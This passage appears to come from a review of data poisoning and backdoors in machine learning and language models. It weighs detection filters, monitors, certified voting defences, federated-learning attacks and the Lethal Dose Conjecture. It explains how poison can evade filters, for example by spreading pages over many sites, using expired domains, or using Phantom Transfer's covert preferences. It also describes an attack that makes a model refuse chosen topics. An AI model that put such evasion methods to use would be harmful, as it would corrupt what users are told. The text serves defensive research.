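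Developers can also monitor a model in use, so that every user's prompt serves as a test. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple classifiers that read a model's internal numbers and detect that a backdoor is about to fire. In controlled tests, a triggered prompt scored higher than an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. But if a monitor wrongly flags 1% of a billion daily answers, it still raises 10 million false alarms a day, while a poison that affects one answer in a million produces only 1,000 real cases. Such a monitor may also miss a false belief, because a model that has learned a wrong date doesn't switch to a different kind of behaviour when it repeats that date.

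### Screening the training data

False alarms are just as much of a problem in the training data. Souly and colleagues' largest training set had 260 billion tokens, or about 260 million documents if they average 1,000 tokens each. Suppose 250 of these are poisoned, and a filter catches all of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of honest documents. It will flag about 260,000 honest documents, so fewer than one in a thousand flagged documents will be poisoned. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the filter could wrongly flag only about one honest document in a million.

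The developer could discard all the flagged documents without reading them and lose only 0.1% of the data. But filters that look for unusual examples remove more from some subjects than others, so the loss in some subjects may be too large to accept.

Jagielski and colleagues tested four such methods on subpopulation attacks:

- TRIM trains a model, discards the examples with the highest loss, meaning those that the model fits worst, and trains again on the rest. It repeats this until the selection stops changing.
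- SEVER looks at the change that each example would make to the model's parameters. It finds the direction in which these changes vary most, and removes examples that pull unusually hard along it.
- Activation clustering sorts the examples of each class by the network's internal representation of them, usually into two clusters, and treats one cluster as suspect, often the smaller.
- Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the internal representations of a class vary most and removes the examples furthest out along it.

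The researchers gave TRIM and SEVER the exact number of poisoned examples, which a real developer wouldn't know. The table shows both defenses' results, measured as target damage in percentage points, for four of the worst-hit groups in the small UTKFace model, with two poisoned faces for each honest one.

| Group | No defence | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | −2 | 17 |
| 2 | 31 | 6 | 17 |
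| 3 | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 24 | 26 | 18 |

TRIM removed nearly all the damage from the first two groups but slightly increased it in the fourth. On film reviews, it made no difference to the small model and reduced the damage to the large one by only about 8%. The other two methods did worse.

| Data and model | Method | Poison found | Training set removed | Damage before | Damage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
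| UTKFace, small | Activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 | 18.8 |
| UTKFace, small | Spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2 | 29.0 |
| IMDB, large | Activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 | 47.7 |
| IMDB, large | Spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 | 51.7 |

On UTKFace, activation clustering caught every poisoned face, but it discarded about 1,800 pictures to catch a few dozen. The target group barely recovered, and errors on everyone else rose by 3.8 points. On film reviews, spectral signatures found slightly less of the poison than deleting the same amount of data at random would have.

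### When the honest examples are the outliers

Jagielski and colleagues used an artificial dataset to show how TRIM can make an attack worse. The dataset had three groups of 20 honest points, and they added 30 poisoned points to one group, making 60% of it poisoned. The model fitted the poison, so the honest points in that group had the highest loss, and TRIM deleted them. Where honest data is scarce, most of a point's neighbours can be poisoned, so honest points can look like the outliers.

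Even without an attack, honest rare examples look like outliers. Feldman's singletons, like mislabelled examples, have a high loss until the model has memorised them. If a filter deletes half of the 20 honest pages on a subject and none of the attacker's 20, the poison's share of the pages on that subject rises from 50% to 67%.

Poisoned text can also be easier to learn than honest text. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes an attack that trains a language model to refuse requests on chosen topics. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-7B on 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned, and discarded the half with the highest loss. That removed 48% of the poisoned examples, about as many as discarding half the data at random would have. The model learned to refuse more easily than it learned to write full answers, so high loss didn't distinguish the poisoned examples from the honest ones.

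More recent detectors analyze the text itself. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three detectors of unusual text and a language model that rated the quality and safety of each example. In most configurations they found no poison, because the poisoned examples were ordinary, harmless questions and answers about the subject.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, gave the defender far more information than a real one would have. They told a language model to be fond of a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer 52,000 general requests concisely. They then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the target or favour it. This left answers such as a one-line definition of a software term, but models trained on them still came to name the target as a favourite.

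A filter given the target and exact details of how the attack worked caught between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poison. A version given less information wrongly flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset. Yet these filters caught every example of a more conventional backdoor with an obvious trigger word. Paraphrasing all the answers with another model weakened the attack in most cases but didn't reliably stop it.

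In the main tests of the attack, every example in the dataset was poisoned, so detection methods that look for an unusual minority had no honest majority to use for comparison. The attack's strength depended on the share of poisoned examples, unlike that of the backdoors Souly and colleagues studied. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. A few hundred poisoned examples in a web crawl would therefore probably have no effect. The greater danger is a fine-tuning dataset that comes mostly from one supplier.

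Inspecting examples one at a time misses any pattern that is visible only across many of them. It also misses how the examples interact with the rest of the training data. Clarke and colleagues found poison that had no effect until they mixed it with clean examples, so a developer should test a suspect batch as part of the mixture that the final model will train on.

Questioning the trained model worked better against the simple form of Phantom Transfer. When Draganov and colleagues asked models directly about their preferences, a judging model flagged every test of the poisoned models as suspicious, but also 30% of tests of a clean one. Questioning was much less successful when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

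### Why a backdoor can look like an ordinary feature

Outlier detectors rely on poison differing measurably from honest data, but Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that it need not. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on these pictures became more likely to label anything with a hat as a cat. The poisoned pictures were still plausible training data, because a cat wearing a hat is correctly labelled as a cat.

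An attacker may not have to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and antlers make a CIFAR-10 classifier more likely to label an image "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that models trained on clean data have natural counterparts to most kinds of planted backdoor. Whether an object such as a hat is part of an attack depends on who put it in the pictures and why, which the pictures don't show.

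Every defence therefore needs an assumption about the data or the attack. Activation clustering and spectral signatures assume that poison forms a separate group in the network's internal representation, and attackers who know this can design poison that doesn't. Some voting defences assume that every feature a model needs appears in more honest examples than the attacker can plant. Khaddaj and colleagues, citing Feldman, consider this unrealistic because many useful features are rare.

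They propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a given feature, when k of the examples it trained on have that feature. The feature's strength is the gain from adding one more:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

If a backdoor works, g is low without the poison and high with all of it, so g must rise steeply somewhere in between. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if another feature with as many examples were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, and a defence would have no reason to single out the attacker's trigger.

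To find the strongest feature without knowing what it is, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks for each experiment, usually on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10. They used the results to estimate how much each training picture affects the model's output on every other picture. Poisoned pictures reinforce each other, so the researchers searched for sets of pictures with the largest combined effect on the model's output for those same pictures. They then removed the 10% of pictures that appeared most often in these sets.

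This worked against all eight backdoors the researchers tried, which poisoned 1.5% to 10% of the data. In the first experiment, accuracy on pictures with the trigger rose from 19.9% to 85.1%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 86.6% to 85.1%. Spectral signatures raised accuracy with the trigger only to 31.0%, and activation clustering didn't raise it at all. One experiment initially failed because there was so much poison that the backdoor worked fully with half the data, so adding another poisoned picture made no difference. They fixed this by training the networks on 30% of the data instead.

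The method would be hard to apply to rare subjects in a web crawl. Nobody can train 100,000 large language models to check one dataset. Even on CIFAR-10, removing 5,000 pictures to catch 750 poisoned ones discards at least 4,250 honest ones. Khaddaj and colleagues cite a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because adding a single picture of it can noticeably improve accuracy. In a dataset full of rare groups, their search might well pick out honest ones.

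### Sources, tracing and targeted tests

Records of who supplied each example provide the information that the examples themselves lack. Draganov and colleagues recommend such records alongside audits of the data and the model, although they didn't test them. A developer who has them can count how many independent sources stand behind each topic. If source i supplied a share s_i of a topic's documents, one common measure is

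effective number of sources = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

If 20 people each write one honest page on an obscure topic and one attacker writes 100, the 120 pages count as only about 1.4 sources. The same count would have flagged the Scots Wikipedia, where one teenager had created or edited half the articles, even if nobody at the company training the model could read Scots.

A low count justifies a closer look but doesn't prove poisoning, because many small subjects depend on one honest enthusiast. An attacker can also evade this check easily by spreading the 100 pages over 100 websites, which raises the count to 120. The developer then has to judge whether the sites are independent, for example by checking who owns them, when their pages appeared and whether they share wording. Attackers can make this harder by buying expired domains, which come with an honest history. The honest sites may also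 be less independent than they look if most of them copied the same encyclopedia article.

Once someone notices a suspicious answer, the developer can trace it back to the training examples that caused it. This avoids the base-rate problem, because the developer looks only for documents that affect one answer. A plain text search may be enough when the poison states the false claim openly. The developer could also search for a poisoned example recovered by Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner. After finding one poisoned document, the developer could use source records to find others from the same supplier.

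Detecting poison that never mentions its target requires measuring how training examples influence the model. Feldman and Zhang did this by retraining with and without the suspect examples, but that takes too much compute for a large language model. Influence functions estimate an example's effect without retraining, but Jagielski and colleagues cite evidence that these estimates are unreliable for deep networks.

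Tests aimed at particular topics can be far smaller than random ones. If a model gives the planted answer to half of the questions on a poisoned topic, five questions are enough for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it does so for a tenth of them, 29 are enough. Testing 1,000 sensitive topics, such as medicines, elections and security settings, would then take 29,000 questions instead of millions. The testers also know in advance which experts they need to check the answers. But they have to think of the topic first, so this approach can't find an arbitrary trigger and works best on subjects that many people care about, which are often the ones with plenty of honest data.

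### Larger datasets and thinner regions

A larger training set produces more false alarms, but the number of poisoned documents in an unused trigger's region can stay the same. The table extends the earlier example of a filter that catches all 250 poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest ones.

| Documents in the training set | Honest documents flagged | Flagged documents for each poisoned one |
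|---|---|---|
| 260 million | 260,000 | about 1,000 |
| 2.6 billion | 2.6 million | about 10,000 |
| 26 billion | 26 million | about 100,000 |

Comparing examples with each other becomes less useful as the data on a subject gets scarcer, because the honest examples may be in the minority. But reading all the data becomes easier. One person could read 120 pages about a village in a day or two, and would probably notice that 100 of them make the same claim. No one could read a million pages on a subject, but 100 poisoned pages among that many would usually matter much less.

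Poison is hard to detect because so many subjects have little honest training data. A person who spent a day checking each of a million obscure subjects would need about 4,000 working years. A language model could read the pages much faster, but it would have nothing to check them against on a subject with no other sources.

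## Defences by voting and averaging, and what they cost on rare inputs

A developer who can't find the poison can still limit how much any one example affects the model's answers. The usual way is to train several models on different data, or to collect updates from many contributors, and then combine the results by voting or averaging. Some of these methods have a mathematical guarantee that holds whatever the poison looks like. They reduce accuracy most on rare inputs, because there are few honest examples of those inputs and a system that keeps small groups of examples from changing its answers can't learn from them.

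### One example, one vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced the method that most later work builds on, known as DPA. It has four steps:

1. A hash function, which turns any file into a number by a fixed rule, assigns each training example to one of k parts. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values and took the remainder after dividing by k.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each part.
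3. Each of the k models votes on the answer to a new input.
4. The system returns the answer with the most votes.

The developer assigns each example to a part of the training data based only on the example itself, so adding or deleting one example doesn't move the others. It changes only one part, which affects only the model trained on that part and at most one vote. For this to hold exactly, training must be repeatable, so the developer sorts the examples in each part and fixes the random choices in advance.

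Suppose 35 of 50 models vote "cat" and 15 vote "dog". Each poisoned example can turn at most one "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, which narrows the gap of 20 by two. After nine such changes the count is 26 to 24, and "cat" still wins. In general, the answer can't change as long as the number of added or deleted examples is at most

r = (n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2, rounded down

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition. The proof assumes the worst, that a single bad example gives the attacker full control of the model trained on it.

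Since r can't exceed k/2, a strong guarantee requires many models, which leaves each with less data. The table shows this for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The last column gives the number of changes at which half of the test pictures are still guaranteed a right answer.

| Data | Training pictures | Models, k | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median guarantee |
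|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Handwritten digits are so uniform that 20 pictures are enough to train a useful voting model. Photographs vary more, and a vote among 1,000 models on CIFAR-10 is wrong more often than right.

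The results are much better if the attacker can change labels but not pictures, because all the models can then share features learned from all the pictures without their labels. With 1,000 models, this version kept 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its median guarantee covered 392 changed labels. But an attacker who publishes new pages or pictures can control more than the labels.

### Reusing examples, and the cost at larger scale

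*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) strengthened the guarantee by giving each example to several models. The method splits the data into k × d small parts, sends each part to d of k × d models, and has all the models vote. One poisoned example still reaches a fraction 1/k of the models, but some of those may already give the wrong answer, so poisoning them gains the attacker no further votes.

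DPA's proof has to assume that each poisoned example narrows the gap between the top two answers by 2/k of the votes. With Finite Aggregation, the most it can do is

(1 + a − b) / k

where a and b are the shares of the affected models that vote for the winner and for the runner-up. On CIFAR-10, with k = 50 and d = 32, this raised the share of pictures with a guaranteed right answer against ten changes from 46.4% to 50.3%. That was the largest gain on CIFAR-10, and it took 1,600 models instead of 50. The largest gains on MNIST and GTSRB were 3.1 and 4.8 percentage points.

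Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), in which models trained on separate parts of the data vote on each answer. They used shrunken versions of ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures. A single model was right on 52.5% of test pictures. The vote was right on 35.9% with three models and 18.3% with 16, when each model had about 80 pictures per class. Training all 16 took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for the single model, because the researchers used narrower networks for the smaller parts. Classifying the 50,000 test pictures took about eight times as long as with the single model.

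The vote also weakened attacks far larger than the guarantee covers. With 16 models, the guarantee covers at most eight changes. When the researchers mislabelled 1,281 pictures that carried a one-pixel trigger, the attack succeeded 67.4% of the time against the single model and 0.4% against the vote. Splitting the data had left each model with only about 80 poisoned pictures, too few to learn the trigger. A larger trigger was harder to stop. With 32 poisoned pictures, the vote cut the attack's success rate from 70.3% to 22.5%, but with 384 it made almost no difference.

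Splitting the training data among three models might also stop the pretraining backdoors of Souly and colleagues, which failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250. Each model would receive about 83 of the 250. Nobody has tried this, and an attacker could respond by planting three times as many documents.

A guarantee for pretraining would be much harder to achieve. To withstand 250 added documents, the winning answer needs a lead of more than 500 votes, which requires more than 500 models. If a developer split the 260 billion tokens of Souly and colleagues' largest run among 1,000 models, each would get 260 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of 13 million parameters, a thousandth of the original size.

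### Voting on generated text

Voting is more practical in post-training, where the datasets are smaller. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) had the models vote on each token of an answer. A guarantee that no token will change is stricter than most users need, since many changes of wording are harmless. Ghitu and Wicker therefore added a guarantee that the attacker can't cause a particular harmful output.

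Suppose 100 models vote on a dose, with 60 for 2 mg, 30 for 3 mg and 10 for 20 mg. An attacker would have to switch 16 votes from 2 mg to 3 mg for 3 mg to win outright, but 26 votes from 2 mg for the dangerous 20 mg dose to win.

Ghitu and Wicker gave this kind of guarantee for the commands an agent issues when an attacker had modified up to 0.5% of the dataset. In tests with practical backdoors, voting cut the attack success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. The system is slow because it runs every model for every answer. Training only part of each model reduces the delay but weakens the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't cover poison from pretraining if the voting models all start from the same pretrained model.

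Voting defences may eventually need fewer models. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many changed labels each model can withstand, instead of assuming that one is enough to flip its vote. When the individual models were robust, splitting the training data into a few large parts gave stronger guarantees than splitting it into very many small ones. The result covers changed labels and very wide networks, but not added documents.

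### What the vote does to a rare subject

Suppose a developer trains 1,000 models, each on a separate part of the training set, and the set has 30 honest examples on some subject. The hash function sends these to at most 30 parts, so at least 970 models have no honest examples on the subject and can only answer from general patterns. If 700 of those models make the same plausible mistake and 270 happen to be right, the wrong answer wins by 700 votes to 300, even when all 30 informed models are right. The defence then guarantees that about 200 poisoned examples could not change this wrong answer.

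The informed models could decide the outcome only if the other 970 were almost evenly split. Their limited influence follows from the guarantee, which covers deletions as well as additions. If an answer is safe against 30 changes, deleting all 30 honest examples would not change it, so the system gives the same answer it would have given with no data on the subject. The same is true of any defence that guarantees an answer against h added or deleted examples, however it works inside. If it has only h honest examples on a subject, the guaranteed answer cannot depend on them.

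DPA therefore blocks an attacker on a rare subject by ignoring the little honest evidence there is, which reduces accuracy as Feldman's theorem describes.

A vote may not block the attacker when answers are free text. Models that don't know a subject may each say something different, so a few dozen that agree can win. *SMSR* (2026) describes this effect in language-model agents whose stored memories an attacker had poisoned. The honest replies said "I don't know" in many different ways. When the system counted only identical replies as agreeing, the attack succeeded in 93.3% of 15 runs. Sorting the replies by verdict before counting cut this to 13.3% on the same runs, though the rate was 37.8% in a larger test. On a rare subject, a vote counted by verdict would probably block the attacker, but the winning answer would be "I don't know".

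Backdoor triggers are different, because honest training data contains nothing about them that voting or averaging could lose. Models trained without the poison respond as if the trigger weren't there, which is what the developer wants.

### A limit on every defence

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a limit on how well any defence could keep rare knowledge while rejecting poison. They conjectured that if the best possible learner needs n clean examples to get a certain input right, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N.

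Let n be the smallest number of clean examples with which some learner answers that input correctly with probability at least τ. The conjecture is that, for any learner, an attacker who knows what clean data looks like and can both add and delete examples can leave the learner no better than chance by changing, on average, on the order of N/n examples. The idea is that once one example in n is bad, a typical sample of n examples, the fewest a learner can work with, contains a bad one.

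The same paper proves the conjecture for three kinds of problem. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Problem | Clean examples needed | Changes that defeat any defence |
|---|---|---|
| m equally common inputs with unrelated labels | m | N/m |
| k groups that the learner can already tell apart but not name | k | N/k |
| k classes that form round clouds of points | k/Δ | NΔ/k |

In the last row, Δ is close to zero when the input is almost as near to the centre of another class as to the centre of its own. A more general argument uses two possible worlds whose data differ by a small amount δ but which have different right answers. Telling them apart takes at least on the order of 1/δ examples, and an attacker can make them look identical by changing about δN of them. This supports the conjecture but doesn't prove it for every problem.

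If the conjecture is true, DPA is close to the best possible defence. A developer can split N examples among N/n models, with n examples each, and the vote will tolerate on the order of N/n poisoned examples. Further progress would then have to come from learners that need less data. The researchers trained their models on automatically altered copies of the pictures, which helps a model learn more from a small dataset. At similar accuracy, this doubled the number of changes that DPA could tolerate on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on GTSRB.

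The conjecture has a simple consequence for a rare region. Suppose a random honest example falls in the region with probability p, and only examples from the region reveal the right answer there. The chance that n examples include at least one from the region is at most np. Without one, the learner has to guess, and is right with some probability g. To be right with probability τ, it therefore needs

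g + np ≥ τ, or n ≥ (τ − g)/p

So n is at least of the order of 1/p, and the tolerance is at most of the order of

N / (1/p) = Np

This is the expected number of honest examples in the region. For a subject with 20 honest pages in a billion, no defence could withstand many times more than 20 poisoned ones. The first row of the table is this case with p = 1/m, so the limit is proved for that row. Jagielski and colleagues' Theorem 7.1 gave a similar number for learners that decide each group separately.

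The limit is looser if other data helps. A model that knows the grammar of a language may need only one example of a rare verb to use it correctly, and a false claim may contradict facts from better-documented subjects. For triggers, n can be small and the tolerance high, because a learner that ignores the trigger can answer correctly using ordinary data. The theory therefore leaves room for good defences against triggers, provided the developer can build such a learner, but very little room for defences that protect isolated facts.

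### Averaging updates from many devices

Federated learning trains one model on data that stays on many people's devices, for example to predict the next word people will type on their phones. In each round, a server sends the current model to a random selection of devices. Each device trains the model on its own data and sends back the changes, which the server averages. With many honest participants, averaging should dilute the changes sent by a few malicious ones.

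*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) showed that averaging often fails to protect against poisoning on rare inputs. The paper defines a p-edge-case set as a set of labelled examples whose inputs each occur with probability at most p, for some small p above zero. It excludes inputs that never occur because these are easier to detect. The researchers collected such examples for five tasks and gave them false labels.

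| Task | Rare inputs | Planted answer | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Southwest Airlines planes | "truck" | 200 |
| Handwritten digits | sevens from old Swedish church records | "1" | 3,383 |
| ImageNet photographs | people in traditional Cretan dress | an unrelated class | 1,000 |
| Tweets sorted by sentiment | praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | "negative" | 1,948 |
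| Next word in Reddit comments | sentences about Athens | an unflattering word | 80,000 |

The attack could plant the false answers when 0.5% to 1% of participants were malicious. In *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning*, Neves (2025) reports that a backdoor on the same airline's planes still worked 96.3% of the time 600 training rounds after the attack ended. A backdoor on ordinary pictures of dogs, which honest participants kept correcting, worked 54.7% of the time by then. Rare backdoors don't always last, though; the one about Athens, for example, disappeared within 300 rounds.

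Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues tested five defences. Norm clipping caps the size of each participant's update. Krum keeps only the update closest to the others, and Multi-Krum keeps several. A fourth method replaces the average with a kind of median, and a fifth adds random noise to the averaged model. Attackers who could send the server any update they liked got past all five. Those who could change only their own data got past clipping and the median, but Krum stopped them. Multi-Krum stopped them on photographs but not on tweets.

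Krum blocked the attack but also excluded honest participants with rare data. The researchers gave ten honest participants correctly labelled pictures of Southwest planes, and Krum never accepted an update from any of them. Multi-Krum occasionally did, but only when several of them took part in the same round. In another test, one honest participant had 588 correctly labelled pictures of planes from WOW, another airline. Krum rejected updates from both this participant and the attacker, and the finished model did poorly on WOW's planes. With no defence, the model learned from both. Adding noise, another defence, lowered accuracy more on Southwest planes than on planes in general. Outlier filters also removed honest rare examples from an ordinary training set.

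Later work has treated such attacks as a standard threat. *FL-PLAS* (2025), which proposes a defence, describes edge-case backdoors as easier to overlook because they leave most data unaffected. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, included them in a common test suite with 14 attacks and 17 defences, after finding that earlier studies' settings differed too much for a fair comparison of their results.

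### Adding honest examples

By collecting more examples of rare inputs, a developer can avoid having to either ignore the few it has or trust them. *Attack of the Tails* tests this directly. When honest participants held half of the rare examples, correctly labelled, the attack became weaker on all five tasks, though it still worked fairly well. It became weaker again when they held 90%.

Fendley and colleagues report that further training language models on clean data worked quite well against some attacks, but it took more computing and more clean data, and it didn't protect against everything. In some cases, putting correct examples in the prompt also helped. Nobody has tested whether adding trusted pages on thousands of obscure subjects before pretraining would protect them.

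The main burden is labour. If a simple majority is enough, outweighing 100 poisoned pages takes just over 100 honest ones. If a poisoned page were as efficient as a Nightshade picture, it would take about 5,000 honest pages. Producing even 100 pages on each of a million subjects, at an hour a page, would take about 50,000 working years, so a developer would have to choose the subjects where a false answer does the most harm.

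Repeating existing trusted pages would be much cheaper. It might also make rare facts appear more often than the minimum frequency that Gu and colleagues found a model needs to learn them, but it would reinforce any errors in those pages. In federated learning, the server may have no trusted data to add. Some defences assume that it has such data, which Dao and colleagues consider contrary to the purpose of keeping data private.

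### Capping each source

A developer can also limit any one contributor's influence. The original form of federated averaging gives more weight to participants who report having more data, so an attacker can gain influence by exaggerating how much it has. Dao and colleagues use a version that gives every participant equal weight. Norm clipping also caps influence, but in *Attack of the Tails* it slowed attackers who took part in many rounds but did not stop them.

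For web text, the cap could apply to each site's pages on a subject. In the earlier example, where 20 people wrote one page each and an attacker wrote 100, counting one page per site lowers the poisoned share from 83% to under 5%. An attacker can defeat the cap, as well as a count of sources, by spreading the pages over many sites. The cap also hurts subjects that depend on one honest enthusiast, because it could reduce 100 good pages to one, too few for the model to learn anything.

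Caps and voting can be combined by assigning whole sites, rather than single pages, to the parts. One site could then change only one vote, however many pages it had, so the guarantee would be measured in sites instead of pages. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) gives the general condition for such guarantees, that an item's assignment to a part must not depend on the value of any other item. A subject that only 30 sites cover would still be outvoted. Equal weights are common in federated learning, but none of the experiments on language models described here tested a cap on sources in web text.

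### Declining to answer

In DPA, most of the votes on a rare subject come from models trained without any examples of it. The paper on the Lethal Dose Conjecture also tested models that abstained when none of their training pictures was within a fixed distance of the new picture. On CIFAR-10, this made DPA about as robust as a specialised defence that had tolerated many more poisoned examples than ordinary DPA, in settings where low accuracy was acceptable.

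Abstention would let the 30 informed models in the earlier example decide the answer, since the other 970 would not vote. But it would also restore the attacker's opportunity, because 100 poisoned pages would reach about 95 models, enough to outvote the 30.

The whole system can also decline to answer when too few models vote. If it required at least 50 votes, it would not answer questions about a subject with 30 honest examples until an attacker added 100 poisoned ones, and then it would give the attacker's answer. To avoid this, the threshold would have to count independent or trusted sources instead of examples. People with questions about small places, rare diseases or minor languages would then often get no answer.

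Researchers have tried related methods with language models, mainly ones that look up their answers. Ghitu and Wicker describe a 2024 defence that has the model read each retrieved passage separately and outputs a word only when that word leads the alternatives by a wide margin. For poison introduced in training, they suggest marking details that have only a weak guarantee, such as the amount in a bank transfer, so that a person can check them. On an obscure subject, a wrong detail could go unmarked, because models that never saw the subject may all agree on it.
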